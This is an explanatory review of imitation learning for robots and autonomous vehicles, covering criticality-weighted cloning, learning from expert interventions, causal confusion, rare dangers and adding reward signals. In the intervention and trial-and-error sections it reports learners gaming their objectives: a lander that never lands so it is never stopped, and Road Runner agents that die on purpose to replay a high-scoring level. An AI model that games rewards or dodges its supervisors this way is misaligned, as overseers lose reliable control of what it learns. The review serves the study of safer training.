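Peg insertion did not improve. Ciftci and colleagues argue that weighting helps only if the original policy makes larger errors in critical states than elsewhere. In cube stacking it did, and weighting reduced those errors. In peg insertion the original policy was already relatively accurate in critical states, so weighting had little to correct. That policy still failed in 74% of runs, so either its errors in critical states were still too large to get the peg into the hole, or it lacked something that the demonstrations never showed.

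A separate test checked whether high scores mark the steps where errors matter. The adversary disturbed the frozen policy only at the highest-scoring steps, which made up 5% to 30% of all steps, depending on the task. This lowered success by 13 to 20 percentage points, while disturbing the same share of randomly chosen steps lowered it by 1 to 6 points. Random noise at the high-scoring steps reduced it by at most 3 points, so the scores reflect particular harmful directions. They are therefore useful only to the extent that the learner's own errors point in those directions. The scores also depend on a well-trained critic. With networks saved halfway through training, the high-scoring steps were no more vulnerable than random ones in three of the four tasks.

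Ciftci and colleagues used the weights to retrain π0.5, a large vision-language-action model, and tested it on a real robot arm. Success at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76%, and success at hanging a roll of tape on a hook rose from 56% to 88%. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the first gain is five extra successes and could be chance. The second gain is eight extra successes and is less likely to be chance. Training on a quarter of the data chosen with SCRIM gave 68% on stacking and 60% on hanging, compared with 52% and 48% for a random quarter.

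Training the adversary took 50 runs on the real robot for the cubes and 150 for the tape, with a program trying to make the robot fail in every run. This would be unacceptable with cars, so Ciftci and colleagues also rebuilt the cube task in simulation and trained the adversary there. The scores peaked in the same phases as on the real robot, and weighting raised success in the simulator from 40% to 66%. Ciftci and colleagues have not yet tested the resulting policy on the real robot.

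The same number of runs could instead be used to learn corrections directly. The researchers compared SCRIM with a network that uses reinforcement learning to improve the frozen policy's actions. With the same number of runs, this network reached 0% in cube stacking, against 85% for SCRIM's weighting, but it did slightly better in hammering, at 79% against 74%. The researchers suggest that learning to make a task fail is usually easier than learning to perform it better, because more actions lead to failure.

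### Scoring whole demonstrations

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) scores whole demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy. The method runs the policy and records which runs succeed. It then estimates how giving each demonstration more weight in training would change the probability of every action the policy took. A demonstration scores higher if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely, and lower if it makes the actions in failed runs more likely. On a standard set of simulated tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the data, chosen this way, matched the best existing policies of the same type.

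Agia and colleagues also found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random. SCRIM can also grade whole demonstrations by averaging its score over all their states. One cube-stacking demonstration with a high average barely succeeded, leaving the upper cube balanced on the edge of the lower one.

### Weighting for the worst case

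An engineer can also choose weights without estimating what errors cost. *Distributionally robust* training minimises the loss under the least favourable mixture of states from some plausible set. If every mixture is allowed, all the weight can land on the single state with the largest error. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, avoid this with a method called DrilDICE, which they first published in 2024. It solves

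$$\min_\pi\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(\pi(s),\pi^*(s))\big]-\alpha D(d\,\Vert\,d_{\text{data}})$$

where ℓ is the imitation error, d is a mixture of states, and D penalises mixtures far from the recorded one. The mixture must also be one that some policy could produce. A car can't spend half its time on a bridge, for instance, without also driving on the roads that lead to it.

DrilDICE is meant for recordings that contain the right actions but the wrong proportions of states, perhaps because a camera ran more often in one place. Seo and colleagues tested it in a maze of four rooms. They raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%, and the cloned policy then acted correctly in 26 of that room's 27 states but did worse elsewhere. On a scale where the expert scores 100, DrilDICE raised the average score from 88.5 to 95.0 and the average over the worst quarter of runs from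 55 to 80. In simulated walking and running with recordings unevenly spread over time, it had the highest average in 11 of 12 settings.

DrilDICE gives more weight to states where the learner copies the expert badly, regardless of the consequences. A large error on an empty road can therefore count for more than a small one beside a ditch, whereas SCRIM would rank the error beside the ditch higher. Seo and colleagues do not address noisy experts or changes in how the system responds to actions.

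### What weights cannot supply

Weights change which fit is best only when the learner cannot reproduce every recorded action exactly. A network large enough to reproduce them all can bring the loss to zero under any positive weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) describes weighting as well understood for small models that cannot fit the data. For large networks, any benefit depends on how the weights change the course of training, which researchers understand poorly.

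A more serious limit, which also applies to ALICE, is that reweighting the recordings can't teach the learner an action that nobody demonstrated. If the recordings never show a car on the grass verge, SCRIM can make the learner leave the road less often, but it can't teach it how to get back. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using the scores to decide where to collect new data.

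*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RECON, a method for collecting such data without further help from the expert. The learner practises inside a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of each action. Another network scores how closely the learner's behaviour resembles the expert's. Because the world model is unreliable in unfamiliar states, the learner is penalised for entering them. If the same cautious policy also collects the real data, the world model never improves in those states.

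RECON therefore trains a second policy, the *explorer*, which acts for 150 of the 500 steps in a typical run. With D for resemblance to the expert and U for the world model's uncertainty, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{main}}=D-10\,U,\qquad r_{\text{explorer}}=D+10\,U\,G$$

G, a number between 0 and 1, estimates whether the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour from where the explorer ends up. The main policy acts for five imagined steps, and G is calculated from its highest resemblance score in the last three. G is 0.88 if that score is 0.1 above the main policy's usual level and 0.12 if it is 0.1 below. The explorer is therefore rewarded most for reaching unfamiliar states from which the main policy seems able to recover.

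Chen and colleagues compared RECON with an earlier method, CMIL, that has the same cautious main policy but no explorer. RECON raised the success rate from 30% to 70% at closing a tap and from 41% to 100% in a maze. With a delay added to the robot's actions, it raised success on the tap from 5% to 85%. RECON did slightly worse at pressing a handle, and hammering almost never succeeded with either method. Without G, the explorer also sought out unfamiliar states that had little to do with the task, and performance fell later in training, most clearly in the maze and in a simulated walking task.

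RECON and SCRIM pick out different states. A cliff edge would have a high SCRIM score, but RECON's explorer has little incentive to go over it, because G is low where the main policy cannot return. G comes from the world model whose gaps the explorer is meant to fill, so it is least reliable where the model most needs data. On a real vehicle, an overestimate of G could send the vehicle somewhere it cannot return from.

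### A fair test of a criticality measure

A higher success rate after weighting is only indirect evidence that a measure identifies the right states. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) propose a direct standard, *true criticality*, which is the average drop in reward when n random actions replace the policy's own. They estimate it by replaying a moment many times in a simulator, and can then check measures that need less computation against that estimate. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the player's losses fell in the 5% of moments rated most dangerous by a safety margin based on one such measure.

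For imitation learning, the replacement actions should be small errors like the learner's own, since random actions would bring back the problem with variance. The test should include both typical errors and the worst ones within the limit. It would need a lot of simulation, because measuring a drop in success to within 5 percentage points can take about 800 runs with the error and 800 without for every state tested.

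The test must also look for critical states that the measure misses. Grushin and colleagues point out that earlier tests mostly introduced disturbances at moments a measure had flagged. This reveals false alarms but not critical states with low scores, so a fair test would also sample low-scoring states. In Pong, their own measure, which takes little compute, appeared to underrate some important moments.

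The SCRIM comparison may not have given every measure an equal chance. The critic for the two older value measures was trained only on the frozen policy's undisturbed runs, so its value estimates for most other actions were guesses. SCRIM's critic was trained on data that included disturbed actions. All the measures used the same setting for how uneven the weights were, and that setting was the best one for SCRIM in the two tasks where the researchers varied it. At its worst setting, SCRIM still reached 84% in cube stacking, well ahead of the others, but its 43% on the tap was slightly below the result for variance.

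The test would find safety-critical states only if it scored harm instead of task success. A critic trained only on whether the car arrives would score a car that clips a cyclist and then arrives above one that brakes for the cyclist, misses its turn and never arrives.

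## How much an intervention tells the learner

Even a perfect measure of criticality would only show where the expert's help matters most. How much the learner gets from that help depends on its form. At a dangerous moment, a pupil learns more about driving from an instructor who takes the wheel and steers back into the lane than from one who shouts "stop".

A supervised run can contain four kinds of evidence.

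| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | That everything the learner had just done was acceptable | Which action was wrong, and what to do instead |
| Corrective action | Every other action in that state, if the expert is right | What to do in other states |
| Full recovery | Every other action on the way back to safety, if the expert is right | How to avoid needing a recovery |
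| Silence | That the learner's actions were bad enough for the expert to step in | Whether the expert would have acted the same way |

### Ten states and two actions

Suppose a task has ten states with two actions in each, and every run passes through all ten states whatever the learner does. The task then has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, deterministic policies. If a supervisor stops every departure from the expert's choice, only the expert's policy never triggers a stop. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, 512 policies never trigger a stop. On average, those 512 agree with the expert in 5.5 of the ten states, and one of them differs from the expert in nine.

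A stop rules out fewer policies when the learner can't tell which action caused it. If the cause could be any of the last three actions, the learner can reject only the policies that repeat all three, which removes 128 of the 1,024 policies and leaves 896. A recovery through the same three states would show the right action in each and leave only 128 policies.

When each state has two actions, a stop that clearly refers to one action is as informative as a correction, because only one alternative remains. With 64 possible manoeuvres, a stop rules out one, while a correction rules out 63.

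A learner can infer more from a run without interventions when the supervisor is strict. One such run under the strict supervisor shows that the learner has the expert's policy, while one under the lenient supervisor shows only that it chose acceptably in the one guarded state.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat silence as evidence whose strength depends on the effort of intervening. In their model, a person compares their own action with what they expect the robot to do. If A is the advantage of the person's action and c the effort of taking over, then

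$$\Pr(\text{intervene})=\Phi(A-c)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A person is more likely to step in when a robot's hand rushes towards a glass jar than a plastic one, because A is larger for glass.

Suppose the robot's action is either as good as the person's (A = 0) or clearly worse (A = 2). If taking over is easy (c = 1), the person is 5.3 times as likely to let the robot continue when its action is good as when it is worse. If taking over is hard (c = 3), the person is only 1.2 times as likely to do so, so the learner should conclude little from the lack of intervention.

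With data from 15 runs, the method did best or tied for best on each of four simulated tasks. But the simulated supervisors followed the same formula, so these tests don't show whether real people follow it.

### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, turn silence, takeovers and corrections into constraints on a single function. Their method, EIL, assumes that the expert considers some combinations of state and action good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. The learner trains a score Q(s, a), where high means bad, and always picks the action with the lowest score. Each supervised run adds up to three kinds of constraint:

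- **Silence:** Q(s, a) ≤ B for the learner's actions well before any takeover.
- **Takeover:** Q(s, a) > B for the learner's last few actions before the expert stepped in.
- **Correction:** Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the expert's action a and every other action a′.

B is an arbitrary threshold, and the researchers set it to zero. Training penalises each broken constraint in proportion to how far the scores break it. After every run, the learner retrains on all the data so far, and DAgger's no-regret argument still applies. The argument holds even if the expert's only feedback is to stop the learner, but it then guarantees only that the learner stays "good enough" about as well as its score function allows.

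HG-DAgger keeps only the expert's corrections, which can leave out the mistake that made them necessary. At a fork, for example, the right-hand road might be good and the left-hand one a crumbling track. Whenever the learner turns left, the expert takes over and steers along the track. A learner that copies only those corrections can have zero error on its data and still turn left in every run. EIL, by contrast, marks the left turn itself as bad.

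Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. HG-DAgger's policy avoided collisions after 223 expert samples and EIL's after 311, so EIL did not save expert effort here. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, with a jerkiness of 0.022, compared with 0.014 for EIL and 0.011 for the human driver. The researchers think this is because HG-DAgger's data consisted mostly of recoveries, which are jerky. EIL's data also included the stretches where the expert did not intervene, which counted as examples of acceptable driving.

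In simulation, the researchers also varied how readily the expert stepped in. An expert who intervened at the slightest error kept the learner from reaching varied states, while one who rarely intervened gave it too little to learn from. An inconsistent expert limited how well the learner could perform, however long it trained.

### Interventions as penalties

EIL's correction constraint works well only if the corrections are good. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid such situations.

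RLIF learns from when the expert takes over, so it doesn't require good corrections. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total reward, which is the one that leads to the fewest takeovers. Because the algorithm estimates future reward, the penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions that tend to end in a takeover.

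Luo and colleagues tested experts of very different skill. In the table, 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

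RLIF did far better than a poor expert, but only when the takeovers were well timed. The simulated experts used a separate value function to decide when to step in. It could be much better than their own driving, and the results got worse when it was less accurate. People, too, can often spot a mistake that they couldn't correct well. With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes.

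The theory behind RLIF assumes that the supervisor usually steps in when the learner's action is worse than the expert's by more than δ. The loss compared with the best possible policy is then at most

$$\min(\text{loss of the expert's policy},\ \text{loss of the reference policy})+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The reference policy is the one the supervisor uses to judge the learner, ε measures how often the learner disagrees with these two policies, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and a horizon of 100, the last term is 0.5 points. This term grows with δ, so the guarantee is weaker when the supervisor is more tolerant.

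### The lander that never lands

A supervisor may also watch for only one kind of danger. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft trained to land under a supervisor that stopped it whenever it came down too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the spacecraft learned to stay away from the ground, so it was never stopped or penalized, but it also never landed.

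Their explanation starts from the share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action. Each policy's shares can be plotted as a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid, or *polytope*. The rate of interventions changes linearly across this solid, so the policies with the fewest interventions always form one of its faces. That face can be a single corner or almost as large as the solid itself.

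In the ten-state task, if actions don't affect how often each state occurs, the solid is a ten-dimensional cube whose corners are the 1,024 deterministic policies. The strict supervisor narrows the solid to one corner, while the lenient one narrows it to a nine-dimensional face with 512 corners, where every policy has the same intervention rate.

In this account, a supervisor is *informative* if all the policies on the remaining face do about equally well at the real task. Otherwise the learner needs some other way to choose among them. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing is always right, because if at least two policies remain, then whichever one the learner picks, another would do better at some task.

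### RIFT and its prior policy

RLIF's algorithm already has a way of choosing, because it favours varied actions. Among policies that avoid interventions, this amounts to having no goal at all. Pronovost and colleagues propose staying close to a *prior policy* π<sub>0</sub>, which usually comes from behaviour cloning. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

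where φ is the probability of an intervention, D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and ω sets the weight of that difference.

Suppose that, for a single decision, the prior gives a probability of 0.5 to a fast dive, 0.4 to a gentle descent and 0.1 to hovering, and the supervisor always stops the dive. With a very small ω, RIFT removes the dive and keeps the prior's ratio between the other two, which gives 0.8 for the descent and 0.2 for hovering. RLIF would give each of them 0.5. In RIFT, the learner finds out from the stops what to avoid and gets the goal of the flight from the prior policy.

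The experiments used simulated supervisors. In one series on the landing task, RLIF's policies succeeded in 62% of runs when stops were immediate and 2% when they came 64 steps late. RIFT's policies succeeded in about 99% of runs at every delay. When the supervisor missed 99% of the stops it should have made, RIFT succeeded in 95% of runs and RLIF in 20%. False alarms harmed RIFT more, because each one ended the run, so the learner couldn't observe what would have followed. When 99% of otherwise successful runs contained a false alarm, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

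To check that their results depended on the prior, Pronovost and colleagues built a prior that had learned only from the stop signals. It landed in nearly half its runs, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. This prior already avoided most stops and contained no other information about landing.

RIFT also keeps any bad behavior that the supervisor doesn't watch for. When the supervisor judged only sideways movement, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground. In a safety-critical task, the stops and the prior must together cover every serious danger. A prior cloned from ordinary demonstrations may be weakest in the states those demonstrations miss.

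### When people step in

Pronovost and colleagues tested only simulated supervisors, and human supervisors behave differently. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm over 24 training runs, about 200,000 steps in all. They then used a well-trained policy's value function to check what happened before each takeover.

People tended to step in after the robot's chance of success had levelled off or fallen for a while, even though its latest action before a takeover was about as good as at other times. RLIF penalises only that last action, so it may penalise an action that was no worse than usual. The model in *MILE* has a related weakness, because the modelled decision to step in depends only on the current state.

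The corrections were also further from the best action than human demonstrations were. Some followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had been learning to grasp it from the right. A learner that treats every correction as the only right action may mix two plans that each work alone.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as suggestions. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for the human's actions, on top of the reward for completing the task. It leaves the bonus out of its estimates of future reward, because otherwise the robot would learn to value the mistakes that lead a person to take over. As takeovers become rarer, so do the bonuses, and the task reward determines what the robot finally learns. This worked better than the methods they compared it with, but it needs a signal of task success, which stops alone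 don't provide.

### Late interventions

People who wait for a robot to recover often step in late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the corrections show how to swerve away from a tree, but not the slight change of steering, perhaps 30 steps earlier, that would have kept the robot on its path. The robot learns to recover but keeps drifting, and the expert has to keep rescuing it.

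EIL can make this worse. If it marks only the last five steps before an intervention as bad, it treats the steering error that began the drift as acceptable because the expert didn't intervene at that point. Marking the last 30 steps also penalises many harmless actions. Zhu and colleagues tried both settings, and both did poorly.

Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the expert how late each takeover came:

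1. The expert supervises the learner and rates each takeover from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that has happened or can no longer be prevented.
2. The program compares stretches of driving of equal length. A stretch that drew a takeover from a tolerant supervisor must contain more error than one that an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor let pass.
3. A network learns a cost for every action, so that the total costs of the stretches fit these comparisons.
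4. The same network sees the expert's actions with random errors added, and learns to give each one a cost equal to the size of the error.
5. The policy trains to copy the expert where the expert acted and to keep the cost low in every recorded state.

If two stretches have total costs C<sub>i</sub> and C<sub>j</sub>, the model's probability that the first is worse is

$$\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

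With costs of 3 and 1, this is 0.88. A single comparison doesn't show which step made a stretch bad, but if drifting off the path appears in many bad stretches and few good ones, its cost rises.

People supervised three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, off the road, or on the wrong side of the road.

| Method | Motorway | Roundabout | Left turn at a junction |
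|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

LfDI's advantage was largest on the motorway, where it also had the most data, from over 2,200 takeovers. At the junction the difference was small, and LfDI completed the turn no more often than HG-DAgger. Accurate ratings mattered, since failures on the motorway rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers replaced the expert's own ratings with the level of delay they had planned.

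Another experiment measured the effect of delay in taking over by itself, using a trained network as the expert for a simulated humanoid. With equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 when the expert took over early, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 when it took over late.

RIFT's very low sensitivity to delay doesn't contradict this. Its prior policy already contained much of what landing requires, and it used reinforcement learning, which can attribute a bad outcome to earlier steps. HG-DAgger learned only from the corrections, so late takeovers left it with no examples of the right action at the start of the drift.

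### Which cue the expert was using

A learner can have the right action for every recorded state and still be wrong about the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light and the braking go together, so a network can predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. When that network drives, it doesn't brake because it is waiting for a light that only braking turns on. A second network of the same design, trained with the dashboard covered, drives well.

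This is *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. One symptom is that extra information makes driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier test in a realistic video game that compared two networks, only one of which could see where the car had recently been. That network predicted held-out recordings better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other.

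Their remedy first trains one network to act on any subset of its inputs, so that it contains a policy for every theory about what the expert looks at. With two inputs, the light and the road, there are four such policies. With 30 there are about a billion, so the program estimates a weight for each input instead of testing every subset. It then runs a mixture of these policies, finds the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. One such state is a pedestrian ahead with the light off, where a single answer gives evidence that the expert does not rely on the light.

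On two control tasks, this method needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger, which took hundreds of labels to reach a similar reward on one task and tens of thousands on the other. But expert queries did not work on Atari games, where agreement with the expert was a poor predictor of the score, so the researchers had to run the candidate policies and compare their total rewards. The method works best when each input carries a separate piece of information, which camera pixels don't.

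Later methods try to find the right cue without querying the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find inputs the learner should ignore. Rebalancing the demonstrations can also help. Agia and colleagues had a robot pull a book from a shelf, but it often chose the wrong movement because that movement had appeared with a white background in the demonstrations. Success rose from 44% to 84% after they used a scoring method to identify the misleading examples and rebalanced the demonstrations.

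The most informative moments are therefore not always the most dangerous. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the supervisor's takeover also distinguishes between the two theories. But a car that keeps braking on an empty road because the light is on endangers nobody, so a gate that responds only to risk would never call the expert to correct it.

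## Rare and irreversible dangers, and the case for learning from outcomes

An expert can show the right response to a danger only if the danger occurs during a demonstration or a supervised run. Disturbance injection and DAgger cannot produce some dangers, such as a wheel coming off the lorry ahead.

### How many recordings a rare danger takes

Suppose an event of this kind occurs in one demonstration in 10,000. The chance that 10,000 demonstrations all miss it is

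$$0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

If a dangerous state appears in an average of one in 10,000 demonstrations, an engineer needs about 30,000 demonstrations for a 95% chance of recording it at least once. A network seldom learns much from one example, and a 95% chance of recording at least ten takes about 157,000 demonstrations.

Drivers also face many different dangers, each requiring its own response. If there are 1,000 such dangers and each occurs in one drive in a million, about 370 of them will not appear in a million recorded drives, and about 135 will still be missing after two million.

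### The curse of rarity

Even when the recordings do contain a danger, ordinary driving can drown it out. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, trace this to the way networks train. Each training step averages the changes that a batch of examples would make to the network's parameters. Suppose that only a share p of the examples are safety-critical and that the changes from all the others average out to zero. The others still add random variation. Compare this average with one that sets every ordinary example's contribution to zero. Both have the same expected value, but

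$$\text{variance with all examples}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\times\text{variance with critical examples only}$$

If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large, and a step of the same precision needs a million times as many examples. The proof assumes that critical and ordinary examples produce changes of similar size, which Liu and Feng expect to be roughly true early in training. It also assumes that ordinary driving is uninformative, but a network that is still learning to steer can learn from it.

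Training only on the critical examples would remove the extra variance, but someone has to find them first. Liu and Feng (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, argue that the collection should include near misses as well as crashes, because the learner needs to see what worked as well as what failed. Giving rare examples more weight helps only up to a point. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for unbalanced data handle ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception in driving often involves more than a million to 1. The ratio also gets worse as cars become safer, because they have fewer near misses to learn from.

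Rare dangers are a problem for reinforcement learning too. If nearly every run ends without a crash, nearly every run earns the same reward, and the learner has little to compare. The remedy is to make dangerous events more common during practice than they are on the road. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that virtual vehicles trained on rare safety-critical events could make testing driverless cars thousands of times faster. Engineers can use the same approach for training, provided that the learner can practise somewhere it does no harm.

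### What a reward adds

A penalty for collisions applies even in states that no expert visited, so a learner in a simulator can try swerving each way and find out which avoids the loose wheel. It can repeat the event thousands of times and may become better than the expert, since few drivers have practised this manoeuvre.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested the idea at the driverless-car company Waymo. Their method, BC-SAC, trains a policy on the sum of two terms:

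$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reward the policy earns driving in simulation, with γ discounting later rewards. The second is the logarithmic loss of behaviour cloning with its sign reversed, weighted by λ. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but only the reward guides it in states far from any recording.

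The reward covers two dangers, hitting another vehicle and leaving the road. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. Closer than that, the penalty grows gradually, up to 1 point for touching another vehicle and 2 points for being a metre or more off the road. Lu and colleagues left the rest of driving to imitation because nobody knows how to write a complete reward for good driving.

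The recordings came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips. A separate network scored each clip by how likely Waymo's planning program was to have a collision or near miss in it. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of clips. A run counts as a failure if the car hits something or leaves the road. MGAIL also trains in the simulator, but only to make its runs resemble the expert's, and it receives no reward.

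| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of clips | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all clips | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest clips, the combination failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, but MGAIL did slightly better than the combination across all clips. These results fit the argument that reward matters most where recordings are scarce. Reward does not replace recordings, though, since the policy trained on reward alone failed most often on ordinary driving.

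BC-SAC covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, so some of its safety could come from driving more slowly. But slowness alone can't explain its safety, because the reward-only policy was even slower and crashed more. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large rise in failures.

Cloning from all the clips gave a failure rate of 9.74% on the hardest 1%. Cloning from only the hardest 10% lowered that rate by about four percentage points, without using a reward signal.

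In the simulator, other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. In 15 of a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, another road user ran into the car after it had departed from the recording, when a real driver might have braked. The test is also of little use for measuring the rarest dangers, because the hardest 1% consisted of about 1,200 clips, far too few to measure a risk of one in a million. Liu and Feng put the rate for human drivers at about one fatality per 100 million miles, so a dataset of 100,000 miles has roughly one chance in a thousand of containing a fatal crash.

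### Robots that practise

Robot arms can practise on the real task, because a dropped part usually harms nobody. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built HIL-SERL, a system that learns from demonstrations, corrections and outcomes. An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The engineers then train a classifier to recognise from camera images whether the task is complete, and it gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The operator watches the robot practise and takes over when the robot gets stuck. Each training step draws half its examples from the demonstrations and half from the robot's practice.

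The corrections help the robot succeed early on, when it would otherwise almost never earn a reward. The reward then lets it improve on what the operator showed. Because later rewards are discounted, a quick success is worth more than a slow one, so the robot also learns to work faster. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, HIL-SERL succeeded nearly every time on almost all its tasks, which included fitting a timing belt and assembling parts of a computer. Its success rate was on average about twice that of imitation methods with the same amount of human data, and it finished 1.8 times as fast.

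HIL-SERL still requires a lot of work from the operator. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran it on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, and it reached an average success rate of 83.7% with a human intervention rate of 54%. Their own system replaces most of the operator's help with two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other runs a program written for the task. A scheduler learns when to use each helper, and it regularly makes the robot work unaided to check how much help it still needs. With this system, the average success rate was 89.7% and the human intervention rate was 0.8%.

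These helpers need a known way to do the task, such as a path to return to or a sequence of movements to run. Neither is available for most dangers on a road. A person could also stop the arm at any time, so the low intervention rate doesn't mean the arm could run unattended.

RECAP, which *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) introduces, applies the same combination to a large vision-language-action model. It comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and its full name is "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The method avoids the usual machinery of reinforcement learning:

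1. The engineers collect demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.
2. They train a value function to predict how well an attempt will turn out from any point.
3. For each recorded action, a program calculates the *advantage*, meaning how much better or worse things went than the value function predicted, and labels the action good or bad.
4. The model trains to reproduce every recorded action, both with and without its label as an input.
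5. When the robot works, the engineers set the label to "good".

With I for the label and α for the weight of the labelled part, the loss on each recorded action is

$$-\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid I,s)$$

Suppose the value function estimates a 60% chance of success before the robot reaches for a cup and a 40% chance after it knocks the cup sideways. The reach gets the label "bad". The model still learns from it, but as an example of what to do when given the label "bad", which it never receives in use. As *ExToken* (2026) explains, this lets RECAP use poor attempts that plain cloning would have to discard or wrongly copy.

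RECAP learns from past attempts, so it doesn't need the robot to try random actions. However, it can favour a good response to a danger only if some attempt contained that response or a similar one. For very rare dangers, the arithmetic at the start of this section applies again.

Practice can also fail to pay off in the time available, as it did in the cube-stacking comparison with SCRIM.

### The objections to trial and error

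A learner can exploit gaps between its reward and what people want. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player scores points while fleeing a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how learners discover that dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level. They get killed on purpose because they score more there than on the second level.

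Waymo's reward had a smaller gap in that it left out traffic rules. Of the 40 sampled BC-SAC failures, 7 were collisions after the car had entered a lane where it shouldn't have been, compared with none of 40 for MGAIL. Imitation fills many such gaps, but it does this least well in unusual states, where the policy relies most on the reward. With RLIF, the gaps in the reward are the dangers the supervisor overlooks.

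The other objection is that engineers chose imitation to avoid trial and error in dangerous states. Saunders and colleagues point out that a learner without prior knowledge or a model of the world must try a catastrophic action, or a similar one, before it learns to avoid it. Starting from a cloned policy makes the first attempts safer, but later reinforcement learning can bring dangerous behaviour back. Gao and colleagues add that a failure on a real robot may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

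A simulator may be accurate enough for practising a skid on ice, but people are much harder to simulate, especially when they react to the machine. Saunders and colleagues argue that tasks involving people are also the most safety-critical.

### Blocking catastrophes by hand

Saunders and colleagues tried to let a learner practise without causing any catastrophes. A person watched a slowed-down game and checked every action before it took effect. If the action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a network trained on the person's decisions, called the *blocker*, permanently took over the checking, and the game returned to full speed.

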